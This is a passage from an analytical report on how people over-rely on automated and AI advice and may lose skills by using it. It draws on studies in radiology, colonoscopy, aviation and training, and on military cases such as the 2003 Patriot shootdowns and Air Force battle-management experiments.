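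When the tool gave radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options gives doctors the illusion that the list is complete, so they stop considering anything else. This matters because many people would choose a list of alternatives as a way to encourage an open mind.

Making people commit to their own answer first should help them notice wrong advice, since they can compare the two. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found less over-reliance with this approach. But when the tool is good, committing first can lead to worse answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians who judged first and then saw the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone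 scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9%. When the AI is that accurate, a clinician has more to gain from listening to it than from judging independently. The result is only weak evidence about what would happen with an AI that fails badly on a particular kind of patient.

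One remedy is to tell people which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the earlier literacy trial, three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average accuracy rating from three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

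This is promising, because the light varied from case to case and so could help physicians decide which diagnoses to trust. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the three checking models had no reason to share them. Real errors may be harder to catch this way. If a new disease is missing from every model's training data, all three checkers could approve the same wrong diagnosis, and a green light would make the physician more confident in it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

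A simpler approach is to tell people where an opinion came from. In the Sossavi experiment, second readers corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was a human or an AI, and 13.6% when they didn't. The readers had also seen a one-page summary of the AI's common failures, which may have made knowing the source more useful.

How easy advice is to check probably matters as much as any of these. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis partly because a doctor can inspect a marked spot quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits the trials reasonably well. It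 also implies that cases a tool leaves unmarked will remain a problem, because the doctor has no spot to inspect.

### When a tool is rarely wrong

A tool that is right 95% of the time could still help far more patients than it harms. Experiments that plant errors in a third or half of cases make such harm look more common than it would be in practice.

There is good evidence that people notice when the tool is wrong. In the nephrology trial, clinicians using the AI rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial were presumably prone to overlook cancers that the software rated as low risk, but it helped them find more cancers overall.

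Whether a tool helps or harms depends on which cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. It helps only when people accept its correct advice on a case they would have got wrong alone, and it does harm when it leads them to get wrong a case they would have got right. If the nurse would have missed a patient anyway, the tool does no harm by missing the same patient. A tool with few errors can still do harm if most of them fall on patients whom nurses used to find easy, as some did in the Ohio State experiment.

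The benefit of correct advice and the harm from mistakes also matter. If a tool's correct advice mostly saves nurses from unnecessary checks, but its mistakes delay treatment for sepsis, it could be right 50 times for every mistake and still do more harm than good. The same tool could be well worth using in a clinic where a second reader or a later test catches most errors.

Finally, the balance can change with conditions. Suppose a screening tool raises readers' sensitivity by 10 percentage points on the cancers it marks, and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses, as in the eye-tracking study. If *m* is the share of cancers the tool misses, the net change in sensitivity, in percentage points, is

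10(1 − *m*) − 32*m* = 10 − 42*m*

The tool helps as long as it misses fewer than about 24% of cancers. With the tool, readers find 58 more of every 1,000 cancers than they would without it if its miss rate is 10%, but 68 fewer if its miss rate is 40%. The exact threshold means little, because the 10-point gain is invented and the 32-point loss comes from ten readers and a test set full of difficult cases. But a hospital that measured the benefit in an ordinary year would know only the benefit at that year's miss rate. If a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease then pushed the miss rate past the threshold, readers would have no obvious reason to stop treating an unmarked image as safe.

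## Do operators lose skill when a learning system does part of the work?

Deskilling shows up only when the tool is off, so measuring it requires records of unaided work from before and after the tool arrived, which few researchers have. The experiments on wrong advice measured people while a tool was advising them, so they could not detect it. Sánchez searched the literature on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, from Polish colonoscopy clinics. Comparable studies in Norway and Japan found no loss.

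### Poland, Norway and Japan

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The main targets are adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

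In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

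That rate counts a patient once, however many adenomas the doctor finds. Other measures changed less. Patients with at least one adenoma averaged 1.9 in both periods, and the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was nearly the same. In a commentary for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique finds it reassuring that cancer detection didn't fall, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see. But the doctors found only six cancers before AI and eight after, which is too few to provide much reassurance.

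*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Doctors judge the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument, and no laboratory has to confirm that it is an adenoma. This makes the figure easy to collect, but a doctor who overestimates sizes will score too high. The measure also leaves out the tiny polyps that make up much of the additional detection with AI.

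| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically clear change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while the AI was on. Their rate also looks higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but largely because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. The gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. That comparison could still hide a small loss, because it doesn't adjust for differences between the patients. Those in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors seldom find such polyps in patients with that disease.

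*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, the study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. It tracked the trend in doctors' adenoma detection rates with a cumulative sum. This is a running score that rises after each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and falls after each one that doesn't. If the slope of the score increases over time, the doctor is improving. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

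Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the research team included developers of the software.

Unmatched differences between patients are another problem. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) notes that the doctors found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggests that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial polyps. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the Japanese team, reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The team replies that doctors would hardly have needed AI to see the cancers, which averaged 2 centimetres across, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. If the patients examined without AI did have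 more disease, the doctors' unaided work would look better than it was.

### Why do the results differ?

Length of exposure does not explain the difference between the Polish and Japanese results well. The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months and the Japanese doctors for up to three years, so if longer use reduced skill more, the Japanese doctors should have had the larger loss.

Pedersen and colleagues favour a different explanation, that doctors used to AI may relax when it is briefly unavailable but recover once it is permanently removed. Their doctors had no AI in the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. This explanation is plausible, but the Japanese doctors also alternated between AI and unaided work throughout the study, and their unaided detection did not decline.

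The Polish figures for days with AI also count against the idea that the doctors slackened only when the AI was off. If they had, the gap between days with and without AI should be unusually wide. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, only 2.9 points more than without it. By comparison, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8 points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. The 25.3% rate is also below the 28.4% that the Polish doctors achieved before they had any AI, so whatever lowered detection seems to have affected days with AI as well as days without it.

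A change in the patients could lower the adenoma detection rate without any loss of skill. On 1 January 2022, partway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. Clinics gave the freed slots to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

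Age alone can't account for the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the older group's share of patients would have had to shrink by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the researchers adjusted for age. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy, and detection rates can vary widely with the reason. In Norway, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients returning after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. Zhou also points out that the Polish study didn't record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so nobody can tell whether they were hurrying.

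The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The five women account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The clinics with the highest rates before AI also had the largest drops. Siddique reads this as a sign that top performers have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

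Finally, the Polish and Norwegian results disagree less than they appear to. Exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69 in Poland (interval 0.53 to 0.89) and the odds of finding a polyp by 0.93 among experienced doctors in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian study could therefore have missed a drop in detection of up to about 5 percentage points, and a real drop of 3 or 4 points would fit both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, the estimates would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time.

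The Norwegian results for individual doctors are even less informative. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, but if a doctor finds polyps in 30% of patients and does 100 colonoscopies in each phase, that rate can easily rise or fall by 10 percentage points by chance.

The Polish study is a good reason to check how well doctors work without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI made those doctors worse, because a change in the patients would explain the figures about equally well.

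### Lost skill or less effort?

If the Polish doctors' performance did fall, they might have lost some of their skill and would do worse even when trying as hard as before. Or they might have kept their skill but looked less carefully. Younger doctors can also do poorly without the tool because they trained with it and never developed the skill.

A clinic could test whether doctors had been putting in less effort, had lost skill, or had never acquired it by turning the tool off and telling them they were being tested. Doctors who had been putting in less effort should do well immediately, while those who had lost skill should do badly at first but recover with some practice. Those who had never acquired the skill would need teaching. An ordinary audit of past records, like the Polish one, can't distinguish these explanations. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in every case,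 but reminding doctors to concentrate costs much less than retraining them.

Skill decay seems unlikely among the Polish doctors. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and they still did about 47% of their colonoscopies unaided after they began using AI. It would be odd for such a well-established skill to fade in three months of regular practice.

Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Neither shows that the habit carries over to days when people know the tool is off. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest more charitably that when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may sensibly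 shift their attention to exposing all of the bowel wall and deciding what to do about each lesion. They consider this unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the ability to work without the tool. In reply, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating.

How much a doctor relies on the tool probably matters more than how long the doctor has had it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career doctors did their own inspection and used the AI as a backup, and most late-career doctors had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. Thirteen interviews can't establish a general pattern, but a doctor who ignores the alerts is unlikely to lose skill because of them. This may be why the experienced Norwegian doctors' skill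 changed little, though the AI hadn't helped them either. It makes the Polish result more puzzling, since those doctors were also very experienced, although their AI came on automatically.

The evidence that skills decay is better where people have gone years without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

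### Pilots

Aviation researchers have studied this kind of skill loss for longer than anyone, though the automation in their studies follows written rules and doesn't learn. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much the automation did. The autopilot flew in some conditions and the pilots flew by hand in others, using basic instrument readings in the most demanding one. The researchers recorded how often a pilot strayed significantly from the intended speed, altitude or course.

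The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The pilot has to build a mental picture and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation. Older research on pilots returning from a break similarly found that well-learned hand skills lasted longer than memory for procedures.

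Having pilots fly by hand now and then may therefore not be enough to preserve their skill, because a pilot can steer by hand for an hour while relying on the map display for all the navigation. When the automation fails, working out where the aircraft is and what it is doing may be harder than steering it. The study is limited, though, because nobody had tested the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so some of them may always have found the mental work harder than the steering.

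Haslbeck and Hörmann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) seems at first to contradict Casner. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, using needles that show how far the aircraft is from the correct path to the runway. Pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience, experience on that type of aircraft, or time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hörmann were particularly concerned about long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month.

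The studies probably reached different results because they measured different things. Casner's team counted errors large enough to matter operationally, and a pilot can become less precise for a long time before making one. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured the loss of precision itself. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily and also make few landings, so Haslbeck and Hörmann could not determine how much of the loss was due to automation. Their study does show that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent flying, which is the reasoning behind rules that require recent practice.

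Pilots may not notice that they have lost skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. On every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline transport licence, although they believed they had kept a high level of skill.

If the split that Casner found also exists in medicine, colonoscopy may be less prone to skill loss than some other tasks. Spotting a polyp is a practised visual skill, closer to scanning instruments than to navigating without a map. A doctor who uses a language model to work through difficult diagnoses hands over much more of the thinking and might lose more skill. This is a guess that the colonoscopy studies can't confirm or rule out.

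### Trainees

The doctors and pilots in most of these studies had learned their jobs before they had the tool. The effects could be very different for people who learn with the tool from the start. The Air France copilots, who had never learned to fly by hand at high altitude, show how serious a missing skill can be.

The most direct evidence on trainees is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six doctors did alone, without AI. Three had learned colonoscopy with AI and three without it, and all six had done at least 500 supervised procedures.

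| Unaided performance after training | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion (flat and easy to miss) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Typical time spent withdrawing the camera | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The researchers think the first group learned from frequent alerts during training to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, which would be the opposite of deskilling. The withdrawal times are consistent with this explanation, but they are missing for 38% of the colonoscopies.

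The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and doctors differ a lot. The researchers cite adenoma detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees elsewhere. If individual trainees typically vary by about 5 percentage points, two groups of three will often differ by that much by chance. The doctors also weren't randomly assigned to their training. The result makes it harder to claim that training with AI always hinders doctors from learning to spot adenomas, but it can't show that such training is better.

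The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basics without AI. Three of the seven also did too few colonoscopies in the final phase to judge their performance.

Radiology residents who always see the tool's answer first may get little practice at forming their own opinion. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists the most. If they had been learning on the job, they would have practised agreeing with the mistakes. But the experiment only measured how radiologists followed advice in a single session, so it can't show whether residents who train for years with a tool end up less able to read an image alone.

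Experiments outside medicine have tested learning more directly. Lenharo describes a 2026 trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task that required them to learn something new. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The group with the assistant did especially badly at finding errors in code, which supervisors of AI-written code have to do. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the assistant didn't make them significantly faster.

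The same paper describes a trial of 211 people that found the opposite. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had the assistant. In the coding trial too, engineers who engaged with the material learned more than those who delegated the work. Asking for explanations may well protect learning, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

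A teacher can easily miss a loss of skill, because work done with the tool looks good. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the middle one. Their scores with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the gap may not be all due to AI. Still, a hospital that approves trainees based on their work with AI doesn't know how well they can work without it.

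### Are some lost skills no longer needed?

Losing a skill is sometimes fine. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. On this view, preserving an old skill takes time away from learning a more useful one.

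The argument holds when the new method's failures can be fixed with the same method. A keyhole surgeon who causes bleeding can usually see it and has keyhole techniques for stopping it. But Chehade's claim covers "many" complications, not all, and the remaining patients still need someone who can do open surgery. A hospital could meet that need with a few specialists on call, so not every surgeon has to keep the skill.

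Polyp detection can be tested against the same standard. Suppose AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate by 8 points when it is on, as in the trials Zhou cites, and that doctors' unaided rate falls by 6 points, as in Poland. If *u* is the share of colonoscopies without AI, the net change in percentage points is

8(1 − *u*) − 6*u* = 8 − 14*u*

The clinic comes out ahead as long as fewer than 57% of its colonoscopies are unaided. The trials may flatter the AI, however. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at unaided work because they were using AI with other patients. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking how each trial was designed. If the comparison groups had already lost 6 points, the true gain over the old standard would be only 2 points, and the limit would be 25%. A clinic whose software is off one day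 in 100 would still benefit. (The Polish clinics themselves had no measurable gain on days with AI, and a clinic like that has nothing to set against a loss.)

Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the same meeting as Chehade that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". How many people need to stay in practice at working without the tool depends on how long it might be out and whether the work can wait. A colonoscopy clinic can postpone most of its patients for a day if the software stops, but a pilot can't postpone landing and a hospital ward can't postpone care for a patient who is deteriorating.

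Outages are easier to handle than silent failures because everyone knows the tool is off. In a silent failure, the doctor has to notice a polyp that the software hasn't marked, and nothing prompts anyone to call a specialist. Even when the software is working normally, doctors still have to find many advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions by eye. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, finds that AI's benefit is smaller or inconsistent for advanced adenomas and for sessile serrated lesions, which are often hard to tell from the normal bowel wall. The skill clinics most need to preserve is catching what the AI misses while it is on, and the three main colonoscopy studies didn't measure whether doctors get worse at this.

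## What happens when armed forces use learning systems under time pressure?

An air-defence crew can't postpone its work and may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. Armed forces want fast tools because a situation can change before people have worked out what to do. If a tool produces a plan in seconds, a commander can use the time saved to check it. But if the commander uses that time to act sooner or attack more targets, there may be none left for checking the plan.

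### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An important precedent involves the Patriot air-defence system, whose automation follows written rules. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

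In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic logic was too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

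That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The crews hit no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent. It came to trust automatic mode while cutting operators' training and putting less experienced people on the crews. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

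In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

This safeguard contributed to the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the subordinate batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found the F-18 and destroyed it. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries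 were in or forgot under pressure, much as pilots lose track of cockpit modes.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Vane also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". A person at the console who could stop the launch was therefore a weak safeguard, as Bainbridge's work on monitoring would have predicted.

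*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns, to connect military accidents with flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley also criticises a procurement process in which officials fix detailed requirements before crews have learned how the system behaves in use.

There is still a case for automation despite these accidents. The other nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war destroyed ballistic missiles, and Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a large salvo unaided. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This made friendly aircraft safer, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. The rule did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

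The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and increased oversight before launches. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events didn't go as planned. So the training had probably made crews better at handling failures they had seen before, but they still struggled with unfamiliar ones.

### Plans in ten seconds

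The US Air Force has been testing whether newer software can help people plan during a battle, in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces, work with software developers from industry and the military. The first sprint ran for two weeks in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Developers built small software tools for fast-moving scenarios. Henley (2025), in the Air Force Research Laboratory's version of the same article, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon saying that machine support could make decisions much faster and also improve them.

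*Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second sprint, in the summer of 2025, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone. The Air Force's public affairs staff wrote these accounts, so they are not independent evaluations. Neither figure measures how many of the options a commander could have used, and a fast plan is useless if it sends out an aircraft without enough fuel to return.

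Having many options is still useful if people have time to sort them. Suppose a commander has 15 minutes before the situation changes, half of all plans are workable, and checking a plan takes three minutes and is always accurate. A human team needs ten minutes to write two plans, while software writes 60 in ten seconds. The commander uses the first plan that passes a check, or an unchecked one if none passes in time.

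| How the commander plans | Time left for checking | Plans checked | Chance that the chosen plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team, acts after 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 | 75% |
| Software, acts after 15 minutes | 14 minutes 50 seconds | 4 | 97% |
| Software, acts after 2 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds | 0 | 50% |

If the commander keeps the same deadline, the software helps a lot because it leaves time to check four plans instead of one. If the commander uses the speed to act 13 minutes earlier, the plan is less likely to work than the human team's. Acting early may still be right, for example if an enemy missile will arrive in three minutes. But someone should make that trade-off deliberately, and a report of how fast the software runs doesn't show whether people used the saved time to check more plans or to act earlier.

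The 97% figure also assumes that plans succeed or fail independently. If the software has no record that a refuelling aircraft has turned back, all 60 plans may depend on that aircraft. If they do, checking four of them will reveal the problem but won't produce a usable plan, and people will have to write a new one with less time than they started with. Two human planners who talk to different units are less likely to make the same mistake, though they can both be misinformed.

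The third sprint took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, one participant says the software helps keep options open because it explores many plans, people carry out only some, and the rest remain available as events develop. This is a better argument for resilience than speed alone. If the first plan fails, a commander can switch to another at once, unless the same event has ruined the others too. The sprints tested operators in scenarios the Air Force designed, so they provide limited evidence about events nobody anticipated.

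### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Before a commander chooses a plan, someone has to identify what is on the screen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they saw an opinion attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

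Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, and about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The increase is consistent with time pressure making people more willing to take advice, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which could also explain it.

Participants with a moderate background in AI switched most often, in 25% of rounds with AI advice. The rate was 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and only the most knowledgeable judge it sensibly.

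The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than this account suggests, because it counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which are good uses of the tool. The accuracy results support the account somewhat better. Among people who had done badly during practice, consider only the switches that changed whether an answer was right. About half of these were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. But very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions about it correctly, so the top end of the curve is uncertain.

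Soldiers might behave differently from the public. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison below uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

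| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice. The researchers estimate that cadets followed the AI's advice about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and the public about 18%. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

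This is encouraging, and it fits the idea that military training helps. But the cadets were also much better at the task, which gave them a good reason to stick with their answers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, but they could not adjust for everything else that separates West Point students from young adults in nine countries, or fully for the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, under very different conditions from those a tired crew faces in a war.

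The 44% figure probably overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include almost all of them, even those in which the cadet had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change.

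People under pressure sometimes reject a system's correct advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A rule telling crews to trust their own judgement would have made this accident more likely, even though it might have helped the Patriot crews. Like clinicians, crews need to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but crews have only seconds to do it.

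### One unreliable drone among four

The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a fighter and take orders from its pilot, so pilots may soon have to judge several machines at once. If one drone starts making mistakes, the pilot might lose trust in all of them and stop using capable aircraft in the middle of a fight. Psychologists call this spread of distrust the pull-down effect and have seen it in laboratory studies.

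Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues tested the pull-down effect in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, the pilot monitored four drones, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included one unreliable drone, so across the six scenarios each pilot saw 12 reliable drones that flew with a faulty one and eight that did not.

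The faulty drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the others. This matters for resilience because a pilot who sets aside only the faulty drone still has three left. The researchers had also given some drones different names and capabilities, thinking this might help pilots tell them apart, but it made no clear difference.

With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust. The pilots also knew their job included looking for errors, and the faulty drone behaved oddly enough for them to spot it. They might judge less well if a drone made a mistake they couldn't see, or if all four used the same software. With shared software, distrusting the other three would be sensible, since a fault in one could affect them all.

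Pilots reported a higher workload when dealing with the unreliable drone. They could judge each drone separately, but this took attention they would also need for flying and fighting. With 20 drones or a second emergency, they might have to trust or distrust the group as a whole.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

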